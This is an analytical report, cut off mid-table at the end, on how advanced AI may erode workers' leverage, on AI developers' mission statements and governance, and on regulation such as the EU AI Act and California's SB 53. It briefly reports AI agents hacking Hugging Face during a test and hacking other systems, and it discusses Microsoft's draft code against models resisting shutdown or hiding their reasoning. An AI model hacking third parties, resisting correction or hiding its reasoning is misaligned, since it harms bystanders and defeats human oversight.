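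Replacing people's lost income can further weaken their leverage over government. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then eat, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them for money. The government also has a new reason to keep the AI companies happy.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

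Aligning each assistant with its own user doesn't prevent either result. The mayor's assistant cuts costs as the mayor asked, the bus company's assistant raises profits, and the drivers' assistants do their best for the drivers, but the drivers still have nothing that the city needs.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions will serve people less once they need people less. Institutions have usually both needed people and served them, so it is hard to tell from history how much the need contributed to the service. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the breakdown of democratic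 institutions seriously but treats it as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem "the intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series of the same name. In an earlier version, Drago wrote that AGI looks more like coal or oil than like the plough. A plough makes farmers more productive, so a king who wants more grain has a reason to keep them healthy, but an oil well brings in money whether or not the people living above it can read.

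Political scientists call a country that lives off income such as oil revenue a rentier state. Its government can use that money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and because it barely taxes ordinary citizens, it has less need to bargain with them. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies similar incentives, because those in power gain little by investing in people once AI does the work.

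Oil does not always have this effect. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found that resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Other researchers disagree, but Norway at least shows that a country with strong institutions can keep them after it comes to need its citizens' taxes less.

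AI could weaken people's leverage more than oil does, because oil states still need soldiers, teachers and engineers, any of whom can go on strike. But AI might leave people some leverage as customers. An oil state can sell to foreigners who earn their wages elsewhere, whereas companies would run short of customers if AI replaced workers everywhere. Companies would then have some interest in people having money, though less if AI businesses mainly sold to one another, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

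### How the cost of computing caps wages

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, has worked out what would happen to wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, uses "AGI" in a demanding sense: computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power spent on the same job, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. An employer can get that unit from a person or from α units of computing, so

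wage ≤ α × price of a unit of computing

Suppose Ana translates two pages an hour. In an hour, a rack of chips can either translate 100 pages or produce ten circuit designs worth $100 each. Using the rack for translation means giving up $1,000 worth of designs, so each page effectively costs $10. The rack is 50 times faster than Ana, but an employer still gains by hiring her for less than $20 an hour.

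Someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still find work, because an hour the machine spends on one job is an hour it can't spend on another. Economists call this comparative advantage. But the person's wage depends on how good the machine is at each job.

| What the rack can produce in an hour | Cost of a page | Most an employer would pay Ana per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 designs or 100 pages | $10 | $20 |
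| 10 designs or 1,000 pages | $1 | $2 |
| 100 designs or 1,000 pages | $10 | $20 |

In the second row, the rack has improved only at translation. Ana can still get a job, but she would earn $16 for eight hours' work, which isn't enough to live on if food and a room cost $60 a day. The third row assumes that a design still sells for $100, although a tenfold increase in supply would probably lower both the price and Ana's wage. Comparative advantage ensures that hiring Ana makes sense at some wage, but that wage may not cover her rent.

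Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and playing the piano in a hotel is probably supplementary. Computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so any bottleneck work left to people would hold back growth until automating it became profitable. The pianist may keep his job for good because the chips are more useful elsewhere, but he can't earn more than it would cost to replace him.

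Workers' share of the economy would shrink towards zero. Suppose people and computers each produce $1 trillion of goods a year. After ten doublings of computing power, the computers produce $1,024 trillion and the people still produce $1 trillion, so the workers' share has fallen from half to about 0.1%. They are no poorer than before, but if they all went on strike, total output would barely fall.

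In Restrepo's model, workers' combined wages also can't fall below what they were before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. Individual workers can still lose. If Ana's pay falls from $50,000 a year to $10,000 while a plumber's rises from $50,000 to $100,000, the total has risen. The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A farm in the zone would need land and electricity, and a data centre might outbid it for both. Restrepo thinks AI would help to produce more of these resources, which is plausible for energy but harder to imagine for land.

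How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, a single advance can cut the wages of everyone in it almost overnight. The chip shortage of 2026 suggests a gradual change, but the cost of a given AI ability has been falling several-fold a year, which lowers the cap on wages for work that AI can do.

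### Invention and small firms

Zuckerberg sees the same scarcity of computing power as a reason for optimism. In Meta's August essay, he argues that if people can use AI to invent extremely valuable things, it will make more sense to use computing power for that than for automating existing jobs.

Restrepo's model partly supports him. As Fortune (2026) summarises it, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. More valuable uses for computing would even raise wages. If circuit designs were worth $200 each instead of $100, the most an employer would pay Ana would rise from $20 to $40 an hour. But this helps her only if the value of those other uses grows faster than the machine's skill at translation.

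There is also no guarantee that AI will be used for invention before it is used to replace workers. Under Meta's auction, a company that can save $50,000 by replacing a clerk bids against an inventor whose idea may fail, and the company's return is more certain. Zuckerberg himself expects the transition to be much harder if laboratories that focus on automating office work take the lead.

He also applies his lawyer example to business, arguing that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, but if everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic and prosperity more widely shared. He is right about the monopoly. If one architecture firm had a superintelligence, it could charge almost as much as its human rivals and keep the savings as profit. If a hundred firms had one, competition would push the price of a house plan down towards the cost of the computing.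 People who want to build a house would benefit, but people who make a living by drawing plans would be worse off. The example shows that competition would pass the gains on to customers, but it doesn't show that the firms would need employees.

Zuckerberg answers that there will be many more firms, with fewer people in each. Suppose a country has 1,000 companies with 100 employees each, and AI lets ten people do what 100 did. To keep everyone employed, the country would need 10,000 companies of ten people, each selling something the others couldn't quickly copy.

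If this happened, it would answer Kulveit and colleagues, because a government that got its revenue from millions of small business owners would still have to bargain with them. So far there is little evidence either way. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) mention studies finding that AI makes it easier to start a business. They also describe investors who buy up dental practices and accounting firms to rebuild them around AI, which would put more small businesses under common ownership. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that total employment at French firms reporting intensive use of AI was not significantly different from that at other firms, which gives no sign yet of the shrinking companies Zuckerberg predicts.

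### Jobs in 2026

American employers still needed nearly everyone who was looking for work. *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November but that unemployment was at its lowest since January 2025. Spending on AI increased hiring in factories and construction. The low unemployment rate is partly due to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 1.04 million in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*. Economists cite retirement and tighter immigration as likely reasons. Hourly wages rose by 3%, the smallest increase in almost six years, but that figure alone can't show whether AI contributed.

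SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had got a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The survey couldn't count people who never got hired.

Researchers have found the clearest signs of change among those people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of more experienced workers held steady. Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień* (2026)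 reports on an update that runs to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Companies had mostly hired fewer beginners instead of laying people off.

European results are mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that in Germany, the number of 20- to 24-year-olds working full time in highly exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. Bergeaud and colleagues found that French companies had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed jobs, but also that fewer contracts were ending. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across all 27 member countries. Hiring of older workers had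 also slowed, and by a similar proportion in the occupations that use AI most.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop.

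This is very different from the world Restrepo describes, in which half the workforce could stop working with little harm to the economy. But fewer openings for beginners now could mean fewer experts in 2040. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop paying for training because they expect AI to make it worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made such cuts because of AI they were using.

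### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, read these figures as support for a view they call "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, and its effects to take decades. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Models improve, companies build products with them, some people adopt the products early, and organisations change how they work. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators. They took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the factory around the assembly line.

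Narayanan and Kapoor use software as their test case, because programmers took up AI sooner than most. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can answer for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but releases by only 30%. Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. New York asks companies to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. By late May, only one company had said it did, and that company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. Companies may prefer not to disclose AI's role to the state, but in public many seem keen to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

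Other parts of Narayanan's case now look weaker. In July he thought language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, but within about two months OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He can reply that AI is best at work a computer can check, such as a proof, and that a computer can't check a company's strategy. He also explicitly excepts a sudden break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, although he doubts that any laboratory milestone would put everyone out of work at once.

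Slow adoption is a good argument against predictions of mass unemployment next year, but a weaker one against Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe is gradual. Factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity, and afterwards they still employed people who could go on strike.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply more convincingly that societies can keep people accountable through law. If a licensed engineer must approve every bridge, construction companies will still need engineers however good AI becomes. Such rules preserve leverage only if engineers properly review what they approve. An engineer who signs 500 designs a day without reading them can take the blame for a collapse but can't do much to prevent one. Someone must also have enough political power to keep the rule when a foreign competitor drops it and builds at half the price.

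### Votes and ownership

The treatment of pensioners is a good reason to doubt that institutions care only about people they need. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians are often afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Votes still mattered in 2026, when the Republicans lost the November elections and the Democrats took full control of Congress, in part because of frustration with the cost of living, according to the Los Angeles Times.

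Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a pensioner's vote counts because other people can defend it. If a president cancelled an election, civil servants could refuse to cooperate, taxpayers could withhold money and soldiers could stay in their barracks. No country has yet tested whether a vote still counts once machines do these people's work.

Personal assistants could help voters protect their influence. A voter's assistant could read the whole city budget, notice a bill that would weaken the election commission and find 10,000 other people who object to it by evening. Ordinary voters often lose to lobbyists because each has too little at stake to spend a week on the details, and an assistant would do much of that work for them. A lobbyist with more computing power could still campaign harder, but he would have only one vote. This may be the best political argument for giving everyone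 an assistant, but it depends on losers accepting election results.

Owning computing power could replace the income that people lose when wages stop growing. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power eventually receive most income, so a cleaner with enough shares in data centres would grow richer along with the economy. Most people have few shares or none, and someone with no savings can't buy any after losing a job. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource.

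Shares also provide money more reliably than influence. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", so an ordinary shareholder can earn dividends from its AI but can't outvote him on how to use it. Like pensioners, shareholders also rely on courts and governments to enforce their claims. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will be best able to secure their votes and a share of the income from AI while employers and governments still need their work.

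## How developers describe what they are building

Meta is one of several companies that promise everyone an assistant of their own. One of the goals in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* is to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", and Microsoft predicts a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one. Other developers say they are building for humanity as a whole, and some hardly mention people at all.

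### Seven statements of purpose

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In *Our principles*, the company writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way. It prefers the second and adds that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI on their own.

In 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement to one sentence and removed its mention of safety, according to Willison (2026), who compared successive versions in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. Gioino (2026) reports concern that OpenAI will pay less attention to safety now that its investors share in its profits. In its 2026 principles, which it can rewrite at any time, OpenAI still says that it expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further" (Euronews,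 2026).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind has nearly the same mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

Microsoft calls its goal "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says he has met nobody who can explain how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, therefore proposes systems with limited autonomy that mostly specialise in one field. His example is a medical system that solved 85% of the difficult cases published by the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors solved about 20% at best.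 But he also promises a companion that will help its owner "learn, act, be productive and feel supported", which would require it to work across more than one field. Unlike Meta, he wants the companion to push back when its user seems to be making a mistake.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" without saying whom the product would serve. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has said it aims to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity", a goal that academic researchers could share.

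| Developer | Who should benefit? | Who directs the system? | Who bears the effects if it goes wrong? | Who may stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Everyone | Each user, within legal and safety limits | Workers who have to retrain; humanity, if people lose control of AI | Meta's directors review releases; no answer for models already in use |
| OpenAI | All of humanity | Each person, with democratic processes for key decisions | No answer | Unclear, though OpenAI may wait for solutions to serious problems |
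| Anthropic | Humanity, in the long term | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Google DeepMind | Humanity | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Microsoft | People and humanity | Humans, but not which ones | No answer | Humans, but not which ones |
| Safe Superintelligence | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Short statements leave more questions open, and companies answer some of them elsewhere. DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its main models, so whoever downloads a model directs it, and nobody can recall it.

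Only Meta addresses who would bear the effects, but Anthropic says more about this in the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company's commitment to balance shareholders' financial interests and its public purpose with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". This wording comes from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, which also applies to OpenAI's company. Under that law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. A bystander harmed by Claude could sue for his injuries, but he couldn't make the directors weigh his interests.

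In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that the damages from a catastrophe involving its AI could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the damages also exceeded the company's assets, the victims would bear the rest.

### Who could say no

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Independent directors are to approve Meta's safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. He doesn't say whether they could block a release that failed the review. They would have no say over models that Meta kept for itself, which he considers the most dangerous scenario.

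Shareholders elect the directors, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he could replace a director who refused him. The review still has some value because a listed company has to announce when a director leaves, which would make overruling the board embarrassing. That may be enough to prevent a careless release, but probably not one that Zuckerberg considered essential to Meta's survival.

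At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company that sells ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the company's directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the company's restructuring, calls the result a major loss for the public but acknowledges that the nonprofit kept one critical power. The nonprofit's safety committee can in effect stop the release of a model, and it is not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when it decides.

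That gives OpenAI's directors a clearer power to say no than Zuckerberg describes for Meta's. But the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company overlap. Bret Taylor chairs both, and two new directors announced by the foundation joined both. Altman, who runs the company, also sits on the foundation board that supervises him.

According to Not For Private Gain, these arrangements faced their most significant test nine months after the restructuring. Around that time, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, as Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* recounts. The agents were taking part in a test, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them.

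The democratic processes that OpenAI's principles call for are also hard to find. The public doesn't elect anyone to either board. The closest equivalent was a series of talks about the restructuring with the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, which lasted nearly a year.

Anthropic has the most elaborate structure. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. They decide by majority how to vote it, so four founders can outvote all public shareholders combined on those matters.

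NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust can't directly dismiss the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to elect directors willing to do so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

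The trust even gives the founders some extra freedom. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is Anthropic's president, a founder and Dario Amodei's sister.

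Anthropic's founders will lose their special share after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Thezvi expects this to happen only well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. In his reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan because the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. Trustees who wanted to stop recursive self-improvement would be opposing what Anthropic had told investors it needed to survive.

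In September 2026 Microsoft published a different kind of safeguard, a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes the code as having "a single overriding objective", that humans keep meaningful control over AI. A model must not resist correction or shutdown, expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from the people who review it. If it can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task.

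According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, Microsoft's draft rulebook puts absolute constraints first, then the policies of whichever company operates the product, and then the user's preferences. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same order. This order may be sensible, since it would stop a user from overriding a hospital's rules on prescriptions. But "humans must retain control" is an incomplete description of it, because the phrase could mean control by the user, who comes last.

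Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train its models. It asked the public for comments over six weeks and planned to use a revised version from 2027. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that one of its questions was "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" The word "humans" is one example. A model that obeyed the code perfectly would accept shutdown, but someone at Microsoft would still have to decide to shut it down, and might be reluctant if the model was making a lot of money.

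### Whether "personal" is misleading

People who object to "personal" can point to the history of the personal computer, which Zuckerberg cites as a model. Before it, many people used computers through terminals connected to a large shared machine, whose owner decided what they could run. The personal computer was personal because it stood on its owner's desk and ran whatever software the owner chose. An assistant running in Meta's data centre is closer to the old terminal in that respect.

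The word can also make a company seem less powerful than it is. The Decoder points out that Altman contrasts power for a few companies with power for the people but leaves out a market with many competing providers. OpenAI can present itself as a force for decentralisation by focusing on access, while remaining a central provider. When it offers an AGI that people can use "in whatever way they choose", it also doesn't mention its own rules, some of which no user can override.

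"Personal" often describes whom someone serves. A personal doctor may have 2,000 patients and work in a hospital she doesn't own, but each patient can expect her to act in his interests. If she prescribed a drug because its maker paid her, he would have good reason to feel betrayed. Meta similarly promises agents that pursue the user's goals instead of the company's. If Ana found that her agent preferred hotels that paid Meta a commission, she could quote this promise to the company. She would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had failed to benefit all of humanity.

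Suleyman's claim that humanist superintelligence will always be "on humanity's side" doesn't avoid the problem either, because it doesn't specify which side an assistant should take when Ana and her landlord go to court. The word "personal" at least implies that Ana's assistant should take her side.

The word "personal" can accurately describe the service if the company keeps its promise. It doesn't describe control well, since the company's rules outrank the user's, and it leaves out the effects on everyone else. A doctor may not take another person's kidney without consent to help her patient, and the law and her profession enforce that limit. Meta's unspecified "legal and safety boundaries" would have to impose similar limits on an agent.

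The word "personal" is more misleading when it describes a "superintelligence". Ana's notes and conversations are personal, but only the company's copies of the AI, taken together, might amount to a superintelligence, and those would not belong to her. There could therefore be no part of the system that is both personal and a superintelligence.

### What an accurate description would include

A company could describe Ana's assistant without using either word. For an invented company, the description might read:

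> Your assistant is a copy of a model that two billion other people use. It runs on our computers, and you can have up to 50,000 words of work a day for free. Companies can buy more. Our rules outrank your instructions, and we changed them twice last year. We use a more capable model ourselves. Hotels don't pay us for bookings. Your assistant must not lie to other people for you, but it may compete with them for jobs, flats and customers. Our directors can refuse to release a new model, and our founder can replace the directors.

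It takes about half a minute to read, and a journalist or regulator could check every sentence. It covers deployment, control and effects separately, so readers can see a worrying answer about one even when the answer about another is reassuring.

A useful way to test any description is to ask whether it would have to change if the arrangement changed. If this company began taking commissions from hotels or halved the free allowance, it would have to rewrite its description, whereas "personal superintelligence", "safe superintelligence" and "benefits all of humanity" would fit just as well as before.

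The effects on other people are the hardest part to describe, because a company can't know all of them in advance. It could at least publish what it has measured. In Anthropic's experimental market, people with the weaker agent got worse prices without noticing, so a company selling agents could report how each one performs against its stronger agents. It could also report how often its assistants deceived or harmed people who weren't using them.

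Some details would have to stay vague. A company that explained exactly how it detects people trying to make a virus would help them avoid detection. It could still disclose that it limits such use, who sets the limits, and who outside the company checks them.

Developers already publish some of this. OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's constitution both explain whose instructions come first. But a user would have to read a long rulebook, a price list and a report on the board to learn what the invented description covers.

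### When wording has consequences

Anthropic tells its investors much more than its users about who runs the company and how its products could fail. The risk section of its prospectus runs to about 94 pages and includes a warning that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The prospectus also gives the exact share of votes that the founders will control. A user who gives Claude access to her email, by contrast, may see only the description in an advertisement.

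This difference comes largely from the law. If the prospectus for a share sale contains a false or misleading statement about something important, investors can sue for their losses, so companies have good reason to be precise about votes and risks. Courts are more lenient about vague optimism, which American lawyers call puffery. Zuckerberg wrote that "everyone will soon have invention superpowers" in an essay that, according to Fortune (2026), critics derided as fantastical. An investor would have trouble proving that sentence false, but less trouble with a false statement about who can stop a release.

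Thezvi complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the possibility of human extinction only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. A prospectus can understate such a danger because investors mainly want to know what could reduce the value of their shares, and harm to strangers matters to them only if the company has to pay for it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives users some protection because it can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. They cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer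 harms* reports. The FTC is investigating, among other things, whether the companies misled people about how safe or capable their products were.

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertised an agent that served "your goals, not ours" while taking secret commissions from hotels, the FTC would have a plausible case, because many people would choose differently if they knew about the commissions. It would have a much weaker case against the word "personal" alone, because the company could reply that it only meant an assistant that knows its user.

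The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This test could be more useful when the harm reaches people other than the user. If an AI agent hacks a hospital, a patient there who never read the advertisement wasn't deceived by it, but he couldn't have avoided the harm.

A subpoena demands information but doesn't accuse anyone, and the inquiry may lead to nothing. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone. But he also belongs to a White House task force that seems more interested in helping the American AI industry than regulating it, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection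 laws the day before Engadget's report.

Companies also have to persuade a public that already doubts them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (June 2026), 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Thirty percent of the same people said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Thirty-one percent expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and 23% for the better. They were much more pessimistic about society, with 40% expecting a negative effect and 16% a positive one.

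People also worry about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a separate survey from late June in which 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Promising a better personal assistant does little to ease that worry, because someone can expect to like the assistant and still expect a neighbour to lose her job to it.

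These surveys didn't test how companies describe their products, so they can't show that franker descriptions would increase trust. Someone who learned that a founder could replace the directors who review his models might trust the company less, perhaps with good reason.

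## Governing a system whose effects are shared

Suppose Ana's assistant reserves tables at six restaurants every Friday and cancels five at the last minute, so that she can eat wherever she likes. Ana has no complaint, because the company advertised that she would always get a table, and she does. If the company had charged her card twice, consumer law would have helped her get the money back. But it does little for the five restaurants, which never bought the assistant or relied on its advertisement.

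Consumer law mainly protects buyers from sellers, which works well for products that mostly affect their owners. The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic relies largely on this kind of law, and proposals about AI can also focus on buyers. A section heading in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) refers to developers' liability for "harm to business or consumer", which doesn't obviously include a patient whose hospital was hacked by someone else's AI agent.

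Other laws do protect bystanders. A pedestrian can sue a carmaker over faulty brakes without having bought the car. But a court needs a victim, a defendant and proof that the defendant harmed the victim in a way the law forbids. The applicants who lose the museum job to Ana can't show that they lost it because of her assistant, and beating someone to a job isn't illegal anyway. After an engineered pandemic, the company responsible could pay for only a tiny part of the damage, even if somebody identified the company.

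Governments can also make rules that apply before anyone sues. Some rules govern who may run a model and when (deployment). Others govern who sets a model's limits (control) or require someone to prevent or pay for harm to other people (effects).

### Europe's rules on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act comes closest to treating a model's effects as shared. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. For example, a wrong answer about a medicine could be a systemic risk if a model gave it to ten million patients rather than one.

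The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A chip doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take a month. The European Commission can also include a model below this threshold, for example because it has very many users, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

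Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can examine a model, make the developer restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mainly regulates effects, since developers have to look for harm to people who aren't their customers, but it also regulates deployment when the Commission makes a developer withdraw a model.

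In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that the Commission offers as a way to meet these duties, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Developers can also keep new products out of Europe, which would leave Europeans exposed to the effects of models they couldn't use. But those developers would give up a large market of about 450 million fairly rich customers.

The EU AI Act has a bigger gap, because it applies when a company puts a model on the European market. It largely doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, although such a model could still break into a European hospital's computer systems. The Act covers the most capable open-weight models, but the Commission can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so only checks made before publication can help.

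### California's demand for evidence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to Brookings, developers must also publish a report on each frontier model before they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The European law largely leaves out these risks.

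SB 53 regulates control of AI systems only lightly. Companies still set their own limits, but the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation for breaking their published promises. That maximum is less than a sixth of what OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost at list prices.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law requires companies to have a plan but doesn't require the plan to be good. A company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new policy, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check whether the company keeps its promises.

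*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to address two risks. Legislators who act before they understand the technology's dangers may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down and outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

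Other states have since built on SB 53. Tam notes in *United States* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A weak law can therefore lead to stronger ones, though slowly. DeepMind estimates that the cost of a given AI ability falls fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million when New York's law takes effect will cost about $250,000 when the Illinois audits begin.

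### Promises and bills in Washington

The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

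Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff responds in the same article that companies that put safety first will fall behind those that don't. The companies in the layoff example had the same problem. A law could solve it by binding every competitor.

Members of Congress have proposed three such laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had passed by early December 2026.

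| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over releases | Limits on the speed of progress |
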